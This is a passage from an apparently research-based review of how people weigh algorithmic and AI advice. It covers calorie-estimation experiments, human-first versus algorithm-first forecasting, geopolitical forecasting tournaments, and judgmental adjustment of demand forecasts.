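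This is good evidence for committing first when people receive a single number from a source they know nothing about. A judge who has worked with a risk tool for years is in a different position, because she has some idea of how good it is.

Thinking first has a drawback when the adviser can learn what the person thinks. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, propose that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to tell their advisers their own view, so the advice is no longer independent. The person's opinion doesn't affect a score calculated from court records, but it may affect an assistant's advice if she types it out along with the problem.

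### Better estimates from people who didn't know the question

The strongest evidence against committing first comes from three experiments on estimating the calories in food, reported by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. In the first, 67 undergraduates earned a small bonus for every estimate within 15 per cent of the truth. Half followed the usual order, in which they read the name of a food, estimated its calories, saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. The other half never learned what the food was and had to estimate the calories in, say, "one serving of K" from six estimates by people who had known its name.

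The blindfolded group, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel call it, gave answers that were off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2 for the informed group's final answers. Advice had helped the informed group, whose first estimates were off by 91.2, but its members kept their first estimate in 52.5 per cent of cases. Although they had six opinions in front of them, they did only about as well as a plain average of two opinions, which was off by 74.1. They were also more confident than the blindfolded group.

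Unlike the blindfolded group, the informed group knew the name of the food and had written down an estimate, so its larger error is not clear evidence against asking for a first answer. A further experiment, with 89 people, removed the second difference by showing the informed group the name and six estimates together and asking for only one answer. The group's error was 76.0, almost the same as before, compared with 66.1 for the blindfolded group, so knowing the food was enough to increase the error. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, and then favour the advice closest to it.

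| Average error in calories | First estimate recorded | No first estimate | Name revealed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the food from the start | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Did not know the food | 66.0 | 66.1 | 63.9 |
| Same people after learning the name | – | – | 66.2 |
| Plain average of the estimates | about 55 | about 54 | about 57 |

The near-identical errors of 76.2 and 76.0 come from separate experiments, so comparing them is not a randomised test of writing an answer down, but there is no sign here that doing so did any harm. Recording an answer also cannot fully explain anchoring, because the loss was just as large when no answer was recorded. So in court, moving the risk score to the top of the file would not reproduce the blindfold, because the judge would still read the file and form a view of the defendant, as the informed group did with the food.

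The last experiment, with 92 people, comes closer to a procedure that an organisation could use. Participants who did not know the food's name wrote an estimate based on five other people's estimates, then learned the name and could revise. They changed their answer in about 80 per cent of cases, often by a lot, but their error rose only from 63.9 to 66.2, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the name and the advice together had an error of 78.2. Working out an answer from the advice before looking at the case therefore helped. These participants also committed first, but to an answer based on other people's estimates.

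That seems to conflict with the age-guessing result, but the procedures differed. Rader's participants saw one number and answered only after seeing the photograph. The calorie participants reconciled five numbers and wrote down the result before learning the food's name. With a single algorithm, someone who hasn't seen the case has nothing to reconcile and can do little except copy its answer. The calorie study's procedure makes more sense where several models or forecasters disagree.

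A plain average was more accurate than every group, including the blindfolded one. In the experiment with recorded first estimates, an average that included the participant's own estimate was as accurate (55.2) as one made entirely from other people's (54.9). The first estimates did not reduce accuracy when a formula gave them a weight of one-sixth, only when people decided for themselves how much their own estimate should count. These experiments support combining estimates by formula more than they support showing people the algorithm's judgment first.

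Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that blindfolding may be hard to apply in practice, and that it matters less when the decision-maker knows more than the advisers. All their own questions had numerical answers, but they cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) that found a similar effect for choices. People who had already picked one of three options made poorer use of other group members' opinions.

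It may be possible to keep the first answer and still reduce the discounting. In separate studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had some people consider the opinions from another person's perspective. These people weighted the opinions more equally and gave more accurate estimates than those who kept their own perspective.

### When the adviser is an algorithm

People seem to discount algorithms less than they discount other people. In the weight-guessing experiment, half of the participants read that the estimate of 163 pounds came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. Even 0.45 is low for an average of hundreds of guesses. In another experiment,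 professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. These professionals, whom organisations are most likely to employ, may therefore lose the most by holding on to a first answer.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports a similar preference in three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants counted the crowd in a photograph before and after seeing advice. In the first experiment, they gave about 0.11 more weight to advice described as an algorithm's than to the same advice described as the average of 5,000 people. The preference grew slightly on hard photographs. In the last experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this inaccurate advice less weight, by about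 0.11 when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. People who had already made their own count could partly tell good advice from bad, but a drop of 0.14 is small for advice that is double the true number.

The two groups were equally confident and quick on the opening question, but over the whole first experiment, people with the algorithm were more confident in their first counts and spent less time on each question. This fits the worry that people put less effort into a first answer once they expect to see an algorithm's answer afterwards.

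People give their own view less weight when they receive more advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports that, in a forecasting game with 69 players, those who saw recommendations from two AI systems gave their initial forecast about a third of the weight, as they would if they weighted all three opinions equally.

All of these experiments collected a first answer from everyone, so they can't show what people would have done without giving one. Two visual-puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In one, 27 people who had read that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time chose an answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy then rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, about a third of the way to the AI's. In the other, 80 people saw the AI's answer from the start, on puzzles chosen so that it was right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was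 between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, depending on what else they saw, compared with 24.6 per cent for a group without AI, so they closed most or all of the gap between unaided people and the AI. This suggests, but only weakly, that answering first can make people gain less from the advice of an AI far more accurate than they are, because the puzzles, the participants and the AI's accuracy all differed between the two experiments.

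What a person has read before committing probably matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products sold on Amazon. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some actual reviews, and a final time after reading the other source. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, even though everyone had already recorded an opinion. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. A first judgment based on a product description, or on the top sheet of a court file, may offer little protection if the algorithm's answer arrives before the main evidence.

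### The break-even rule

Whether a human-first workflow is more accurate depends on how often the algorithm is right. Call that share p. The accuracy of any workflow in which answers are simply right or wrong is

p × (accuracy when the algorithm is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the algorithm is wrong)

The AI was right 60 per cent of the time on the law-school questions used by Cohen and colleagues. People who saw only its answer were right 62.5 per cent of the time when it was right and 27.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong, or 48.5 per cent overall (0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5).

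Now compare two orders. Suppose that committing first raises accuracy by G points in cases where the algorithm is wrong, because people hold on to correct answers of their own. Suppose also that it lowers accuracy by L points where the algorithm is right, because they hold on to incorrect ones. The human-first workflow wins if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as

p < G / (G + L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human-first workflow gains 20 points when the algorithm is wrong and loses 5 when it is right. It then does better overall only if the algorithm is right in under 80 per cent of cases. At 70 per cent it is ahead by 2.5 points (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5), and at 90 per cent it is behind by 2.5. With a loss of 10 points, the threshold would fall to about 67 per cent, and with a loss of 20, to 50 per cent.

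The rule also applies to other pairs of workflows. In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who revised their own answers did 33 points better than independent tiebreakers when the AI was wrong, and 37 points worse when it was right. Revision would therefore do better overall only if the AI were right in under 47 per cent of the disagreements, but it was right in 77 per cent.

The loss can be negative. In the age-guessing experiment, people who saw good advice first moved away from it and were less accurate than people who had guessed beforehand. If staff in a workplace respond the same way, committing first helps with both good and bad advice, and there is no threshold to find. An organisation therefore needs to measure G and L on its own staff, and to measure them again if the algorithm improves, because staff may come to treat it differently. The value of p should be the algorithm's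 accuracy on the cases staff see, which will be lower than the vendor's advertised figure if software settles the easy cases alone.

The rule counts every error equally, but a court or school may not want to. If wrongly following the algorithm is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold becomes kG / (kG + L). With the same invented gain and loss and k = 3, a human-first workflow would be worth having until the algorithm was right in about 92 per cent of cases.

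## Forecasting world events: updating after a machine forecast

Geopolitical forecasting suits research on advice because the correct answers eventually become known and the same people answer dozens of questions. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran one of the largest tests, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find out whether statistical models could improve on a human crowd's forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on the competition's second trial, in which 1,085 people worked on 398 questions over eight months in 2019.

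### A machine forecast above the sliders

Just over half of these people, 547 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, used a platform called SAGE, which randomly showed them one of three versions of the question page. The first had charts of historical data. The second added a forecast from ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a data series from its past values. The third also let people change the model and its settings, but they rarely did. ARIMA forecasts existed only for the 177 questions that had a suitable data series, such as an exchange rate. The other 538 people used a separate platform with neither charts nor models.

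SAGE showed the machine forecast above the sliders people used to set their probabilities, so the workflow was algorithm-first. People could update as often as they liked. Anyone returning to a question had an earlier forecast of their own to defend, but they had also seen the machine forecast when making that one.

SAGE's best combined forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the other platform's best, on the competition's scale of 0 to 2. SAGE's best formula also used the forecasts of the 538 people on the other platform, so it had about twice as many forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that pooling the two groups under that formula, without adding any machine forecasts, would have produced 97 per cent of the gain. Some of the people in the pool had seen the machine's forecasts, though, so the models may have contributed indirectly.

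Comparing people with and without access to a machine forecast is more informative. On the questions the strongest model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6 per cent better than those of people who couldn't. Adding a model's forecast to the formula improved the score by another 2 to 3 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Access helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. SAGE also randomly assigned a half-hour training course on probabilistic reasoning and how to weigh a model's forecast against one's own knowledge. The course had a clearer effect (d = 0.56, about half a standard deviation).

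### Estimating first beliefs that nobody recorded

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, found a way to estimate the weight of advice for a group whose members had recorded no first forecast. They studied unpaid volunteers on SAGE, whom the programme had randomly assigned to see historical charts either alone or with an ARIMA forecast. Their model assumes that a person who sees the machine's forecast m answers

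y = α × x + (1 − α) × m

where x is what she would have said without it and α is the weight she puts on her own belief. Nobody observes x. But because assignment was random, the people who saw only the charts should have held similar beliefs, so their forecasts can stand in for the missing ones. If those forecasts have mean μ and variance σ², the forecasts of people who saw the machine's should have mean αμ + (1 − α)m and variance α²σ². The researchers looked for the α that best fitted the data on each question, within a moving window of time.

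The average α was 0.86, which means a weight of advice of 0.14. At that weight, if people who haven't seen the machine's forecast give an event a 40 per cent chance on average, and the machine's forecast is 60 per cent, people who see that forecast will average about 43 per cent.

The forecasts also varied less among people who saw the machine's forecast. The paper reports a variance of 0.073 for people who saw it and 0.052 for people who didn't, but these labels appear to be swapped, because the text describes a decrease and the model allows only a decrease. With the labels reversed, the implied α is √(0.052/0.073), or 0.84, which is close to the average estimate.

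The variance fell by 29 per cent, which fits better with many people each moving a little towards the machine's forecast than with a few copying it. If 14 per cent of them had copied it and the rest had ignored it, the variance would have fallen by 14 per cent at most.

More skilled forecasters gave the machine's forecast about 15 per cent of the weight when updating, and less skilled ones gave it about 7 per cent. The skilled group also gave it more weight on questions where it was outperforming most people. The less skilled group showed only a weak tendency to do this, which could be due to chance. Both groups changed their forecasts more when the machine's forecast favoured the same outcome as theirs but gave it a higher probability.

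A weight of 0.14 looks like egocentric discounting, though Abeliuk and colleagues judge it less harshly. ARIMA did badly on some questions, and in their simulations, trusting it more helped where its forecasts were good and did somewhat more harm where they were poor. They also note that an α near 1 could reflect either confidence in one's own view or distrust of the machine, and their method can't distinguish the two.

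The result weakens one argument for having people commit to their own forecast first. People on SAGE saw the machine's number before entering their own, yet moved only about a seventh of the way towards it. Showing people a forecast first need not anchor them strongly, at least when it appears as a line on a chart and comes from a model of uncertain quality.

### Forecasting with a chatbot open

A language model can give reasons for its forecast, and its user can argue with it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed 991 people who answered six questions in November 2023 about the end of that year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo and told to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Others had a "noisy" assistant,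 the same model told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

Average error was 24 per cent lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the control group, and 28 per cent lower with the noisy one. The noisy assistant came out ahead because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants answered far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The noisy assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer. Without that question, error was 41 per cent lower with the superforecasting assistant and 29 per cent lower with the noisy one. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants needs a new test.

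When the researchers asked the noisy assistant directly for the number of migrants, its answer was 471 per cent too high. Yet the people who used it had about the same average error on that question as the control group, so they can't all have copied its answer.

Schoenegger and colleagues don't mention asking participants to record forecasts on the six questions before they could use the assistant. Participants had earlier answered a few short questions on other topics, to measure their skill. They had to open the assistant, keep it open and send it at least one message, but they chose when to consult it. One person may have thought for five minutes first, and another may have pasted in the question straight away. The experiment therefore can't show how far the assistant moved anyone's forecast, or whether recording a forecast first would have helped. It also doesn't compare forecasting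 with and without AI, because the control group had a chatbot too.

Averages can also hide large differences between users. A 2026 pilot used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Most participants either deferred to the model and so matched its performance, or used it to confirm a guess they already had and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and did as well as the market or better. These results are preliminary, and a preregistered replication is still being prepared. If it confirms them, collecting people's forecasts before showing them the model's would at least let an organisation tell these users apart.

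*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) reports an experiment with the roles reversed. The forecasts of GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate when the models were given the median human forecast. A simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so letting the second forecaster decide how much to adjust was less accurate than averaging, even when that forecaster was a machine.

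### When everyone consults the same source

A crowd's average is accurate because its members' separate mistakes partly cancel out. If they all consult the same machine, its mistakes affect every forecast and don't cancel out. The average can then become less accurate even if each member's forecast improves.

Suppose 100 people each have a typical error of 20 points, and all move their forecasts some share of the way towards the forecast of a machine with a typical error of 10 points. Suppose also that the machine's errors are unrelated to theirs.

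| Weight each person gives the machine | Typical error of one person | Crowd average, if people's errors are independent | Crowd average, if people's errors correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.14 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |

If forecasters' errors are independent, moving every forecast halfway toward the machine's makes the crowd's error two and a half times as large. At the weight that Abeliuk and colleagues found people gave the machine's forecast, the loss is trivial. But real forecasters read the same news and make some of the same mistakes. Even a modest correlation between their errors means that moving toward the machine's forecast reduces the crowd's error, because it corrects mistakes that averaging can't remove. Whether shared advice harms a crowd therefore depends on how independent its members' errors were and whether the machine's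 errors resemble theirs.

An organiser who collects people's forecasts before they see the machine's doesn't have to guess which case applies. She can average those forecasts, then add the machine's forecast once, with a weight based on past results. The machine's forecast should get about 4 per cent of the weight in the table's independent crowd and about 45 per cent in the correlated one.

The evidence on real crowds is mixed. In the chatbot experiment, the median forecasts of the superforecasting assistant's users were about as accurate as the control group's, and those of the noisy assistant's users were more accurate. Without the Bitcoin question, the superforecasting assistant's users had more accurate medians than the control group, and the noisy assistant's users had less accurate ones. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude only that the assistants did not consistently reduce the crowd's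 accuracy.

Asking several language models may not restore the lost variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably met in training. If k equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as good as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For three models at 0.77, this is about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of such models.)

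The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how similar their forecasts are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so the same outcome is part of both models' errors. Two forecasters who know nothing and independently answer 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also old, and they answered from a short background text without searching for news.

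Spiro then looked for signs that language models had already influenced Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but both could have been drifting towards the truth as news arrived. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3 per cent of the way to the models' answers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.3 per cent.

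This null result is weak evidence. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a true effect as large as the estimate, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The three models were released well after early 2023, so their answers only roughly show what a forecaster would have read in ChatGPT at the time. Because the community forecast is a median, a few people copying a chatbot would barely change it.

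### How accurate the machines are now

In 2019, SAGE's time-series models did better than the average person but slightly worse than the best aggregate of human forecasts. Language models have since caught up with much stronger forecasters, though how fully they have done so is disputed.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test. The test uses questions generated from data series and questions taken from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system tested by the institute had done before. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in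 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It also notes that the confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the results fit parity better than superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions. It objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. It also argues that some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are close to questions about data series, and that the systems may be copying market prices. According to Good Judgment, the institute's own earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between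 GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it had been shown.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a model can match the crowd without any forecasting skill by retrieving the current market price, so comparing the two is circular. The paper proposes giving models the market data openly and measuring how much they improve on it. Copying is also a problem for people who use the forecast as advice, because a forecaster who has already looked at the market and then moves towards the copied forecast counts the market price twice.

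The latest comparison from Metaculus avoids several of these problems. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, but the professionals could discuss the questions with each other. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which means they gave the actual outcome about 1 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03, or about 18 per cent less.

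Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, but this result doesn't support that claim. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots in the team were also specialised systems. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots, which searched the news and ran one standard prompt several times, finished 18th of 173 in the bot tournament, so an organisation that gives its staff an ordinary chatbot can't assume it will perform as well as the leading bots.

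### What parity changes

People who largely kept their own forecasts after seeing the machine's lost little accuracy when the machine was a patchy time-series model. Forecasters who do the same with a machine as good as a superforecaster lose much more, and ordinary forecasters lose the most.

Suppose the machine's typical error is 10 and its errors correlate with people's at 0.3. A superforecaster whose typical error is also 10 should move halfway to the machine's forecast, which reduces her error to 8.1. If she moves only 14 per cent of the way, her error falls to 9.1. An ordinary forecaster with a typical error of 20 should move about 90 per cent of the way, which reduces his error to 9.8. If he moves only 14 per cent of the way, his error is 17.7, and his employer would do far better to use the machine alone.

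When a forecaster and the machine are about equally accurate, there is therefore more reason to record her first forecast, but less reason to let her decide how far to revise it. A strong forecaster's first forecast is most useful then, because she and the machine can each correct many of the other's mistakes. An ordinary forecaster's first forecast may add nothing. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, for example, the human evaluators' rankings of new ventures had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.45 with the outcomes, while several models exceeded 0.60.

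The superforecaster and the machine could be equally accurate and still make similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts equally would reduce her error only from 10 to 9.7. In the 2019 competition, the best time-series model and the best human aggregate did well on different questions, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.3. A language model that has learned from human writing and reads the same news and market prices may share more of a human forecaster's mistakes. Neither the ForecastBench announcement nor the Metaculus comparison reports the correlation between human and machine errors, although someone could calculate it from data like Metaculus's hidden forecasts.

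No known forecasting tournament has randomised whether people make their own forecast before or after seeing the machine's. SAGE randomised who saw a machine forecast, and Schoenegger and colleagues randomised which assistant people had. A platform like SAGE could run the missing test by hiding the machine's forecast from half its users until they had set their sliders. The organisers would have to compare the two groups on the first answer each person finalises on a question, since anyone making a later update has already seen both forecasts. They would have to score both individual forecasts and the crowd's average, because the order that improves individual forecasts may worsen the average.

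## Forecasting demand and sales: adjusting a statistical forecast

Companies that make or sell goods usually start with an algorithm's forecast of demand. Each week or month, software forecasts every product's sales by extrapolating from its past sales. Demand planners then review the forecasts for important products, often in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production, and change the ones they expect to be wrong, perhaps because a promotion is coming. Researchers call this judgmental adjustment. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, cite a survey of forecasters at 96 American corporations. About 45 per cent of them said they always adjusted statistical forecasts, and only 9 per cent said they never did.

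Planners who see the software's forecast first leave more useful records than judges who see a risk score first. The company keeps both the software's forecast and the final one, and sales figures arrive within weeks, so it can calculate how much the planner's adjustment reduced the error. Forecasters call this reduction the forecast value added. But the company still doesn't know what the planner would have forecast without the software.

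### Which adjustments help

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied this routine at a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer. (The published version is *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009).) They collected about 66,000 forecasts for the next month or week, along with the actual sales. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61 and 92 per cent of the software's forecasts. The retailer's planners changed 8 per cent in one product group and 14 per cent in another.

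The table gives the errors of the adjusted forecasts as a percentage of actual sales:

| Adjustment | Mean error, software | Mean error, after adjustment | Median error, software | Median error, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1 | 64.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

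Downward adjustments helped everywhere. Upward adjustments at the manufacturers lowered the median error but raised the mean, because some of them were far too high. Percentage errors exaggerate this contrast somewhat, since a forecast can be too low by at most 100 per cent of sales but too high by any amount. But at the manufacturers, upward adjustments also moved the forecast away from actual sales more often than downward ones did (34 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent). Another 32 per cent of the upward adjustments were in the right direction but too large.

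Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, which planners may catch from their colleagues in sales and marketing. They also found that large adjustments improved accuracy more than small ones. Large changes take some nerve, so planners tend to make them only when they have good information. At the manufacturers, the larger half of upward adjustments went in the right direction 74 per cent of the time, and the smaller half only 55 per cent. But size is a less reliable sign of good information where managers want high numbers. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*, a study from MIT, found that larger upward changes reduced accuracy, and linked them to pressure to meet financial goals.

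Across the three manufacturers, adjustment reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward adjustments would have increased this reduction to more than 20 points, but the two figures seem to cover different forecasts. The 3.6 matches the average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts in the working paper, and the 20 matches the average over the downward adjustments alone. Over all 7,405, the ban would have reduced the error by about 9.3 points, well over twice the actual reduction.

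The retailer's upward adjustments look very inaccurate partly because its forecasters often wanted a figure that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, rather than a prediction of sales. They might turn a forecast of 500 into 550, for example. Goodwin (1996) points out in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* that a figure like this is really a decision, because it allows for one kind of error costing more than the other. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to estimate the most likely demand first and allow for these costs afterwards.

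The retailer's software was also weak. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate, on average, than either the software's forecasts or the planners'. A planner has more to correct in a poor forecast than in a good one, so these results may overstate how much planners who now work with better software improve its forecasts.

Later evidence on the average adjustment is no more encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. This counts products, so it doesn't show whether the gains on some outweighed the losses on others.

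### Forecasting before seeing the software's forecast

Several laboratory experiments asked for the human forecast first. In three experiments in *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995), people made their own forecasts, saw statistical forecasts of varying reliability and could then revise. Participants found it very hard to put less weight on their own forecasts, and the problem grew worse over time. Decision support didn't improve their performance. According to Armstrong and Collopy, participants kept overweighting their own forecasts even when they saw how reliable the statistical forecasts were and how inaccurate their first forecasts had been.

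Revising a judgmental forecast after seeing a statistical one still tends to make it more accurate. In a 1985 experiment by Carbone and Gorr, which Armstrong and Collopy also describe, 14 people forecast 10 series by judgment, then made statistical extrapolations and used them to revise their forecasts. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the first ones. Lim and O'Connor found a similar gain in a later experiment with simulated data, and a larger one when participants also had information about what was driving the series. But an improvement on the planner's first forecast doesn't show whether the revised forecast is more accurate than the software's, or than a simple average of the software's and the planner's first forecast, which is what a company that already owns the software needs to know.

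The difficulty in combining forecasts seems to come from having made one of them. In *Combining forecasts* (1999), people who combined several forecasters' predictions did better than a simple average once they could see each forecaster's average error, updated every period. So people can use a track record when weighing other people's forecasts. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, although both groups received identical feedback about accuracy. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite work by Harvey and Harries (2004) as further evidence of this egocentric discounting. A company that wants a person to combine the forecasts might therefore choose someone other than the planner who made one of them.

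Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises forecasters to average the judgmental and statistical forecasts rather than combine them by judgment. He also holds that adjusting a statistical forecast works better than revising one's own forecast after seeing a statistical one. This favours the algorithm-first order that companies already use, but conflicts with the age-guessing experiments, in which people who guessed first did better. A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict, because planners who start from the software's forecast can leave the trend and season to the software and estimate only the promotion's effect, while planners who forecast first have to estimate everything.

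Planners who start from the software's number may also stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Fildes and colleagues examined upward and downward adjustments separately in five sets of company data. In seven of these ten groups, the final forecast tended to exceed sales by more when the software's forecast was higher, other things being equal. They concluded that planners had given the software's forecast too much weight. In an earlier laboratory study, by contrast, forecasters had ignored the statistical forecast when allowing for promotions. The evidence for anchoring is not strong, because the regression had no constant term and a general habit of forecasting too high could have produced much the same coefficients.

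### One product, by revision and by formula

*Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts* (Goodwin, 2002) contrasts mechanical integration, which combines judgment and a statistical forecast mechanically, with voluntary integration, in which the forecaster decides how to use the statistical forecast.

Suppose a company makes a cleaning spray whose monthly sales have a standard deviation of 100 cases. The software forecasts 400 cases for next month but has no data on a coming promotion. Under voluntary integration, a planner who sees the 400 first might add 100 for the promotion and enter 500. If she works human-first, she might write 520, then see the 400, move 30 per cent of the way towards it and enter 484.

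The simplest mechanical method averages her unaided 520 with the software's 400, which gives 460. (Weights based on past errors could do better, as the earlier formula shows.) Another method, bias correction, estimates from past records how far a planner's forecasts usually miss, and removes that amount. Fildes and colleagues' regression for upward adjustments at the household-products company gives

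expected (sales − forecast) = 0.524 − 0.246 × forecast

with everything measured in standard deviations of the product's sales. The planner's adjusted forecast of 500 is 5 standard deviations, so the expected gap is 0.524 − 1.23, or about −0.71. The forecast is therefore likely to be about 71 cases too high, and the corrected figure is 429.

| Procedure | Forecast | Error if sales are 430 | Error if sales are 510 |
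|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 400 | 30 | 110 |
| Planner adjusts the software's forecast | 500 | 70 | 10 |
| Planner forecasts first, then revises | 484 | 54 | 26 |
| Plain average of 520 and 400 | 460 | 30 | 50 |
| Bias correction of the adjusted forecast | 429 | 1 | 81 |

The correction removes nearly all of the error if the promotion fails, but discards most of what the planner knew if it succeeds. The regression explained only 16.5 per cent of the variation in that company's errors, even after the researchers had removed outliers, so it is a poor guide to any particular month. It also doesn't transfer between companies. With the pharmaceutical company's coefficients, the corrected forecast would be about 457. Planners who learn that head office always takes off 70 cases may add 70 beforehand.

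A company that has no unaided forecast can average its adjusted forecast of 500 with the software's 400. The average, 450, halves the adjustment and is closer to actual sales than 500 whenever sales are below 475. At the manufacturers, about two-thirds of the upwardly adjusted forecasts were higher than actual sales, so halving the adjustments might well have improved more forecasts than it worsened. Halving is still a cruder remedy than averaging two independent forecasts.

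The evidence for averaging is fairly consistent. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, an experiment with 68 monthly series, averaging was far better than letting people combine forecasts unsystematically. Armstrong and Collopy estimate that combining reduces error by about 7 per cent relative to the average error of the separate forecasts, which is easier to beat than the error of the better one. They also cite a field study in which American state governments with formal procedures for combining revenue forecasts were more accurate than those that weighted the forecasts subjectively, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

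Averaging is not always best where planners know a great deal. Armstrong and Collopy describe research by Sanders and Ritzman on warehouse planners who forecast one day ahead. Combining their forecasts with statistical ones improved accuracy for products with low or medium variability, but for highly variable products, relying on the planners alone was best. To guard against bias when combining forecasts, Armstrong and Collopy recommend fixing the weights before anyone sees the statistical forecast, basing them on research rather than on the opinions of the experts involved, and recording them.

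Goodwin accepts that mechanical methods are powerful, but he suggests that researchers should concentrate on software that helps people voluntarily integrate statistical forecasts with their own judgment. Some simple measures seem to help. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) reports an experiment on sales-like series that special events sometimes disturbed. Accuracy improved when people had to explicitly request a change to the statistical forecast, and also when they had to record a reason for the change. Asking people for the size of the adjustment instead of a revised forecast was less successful. In Fildes and Goodwin's wider survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

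### When staff get used to the system

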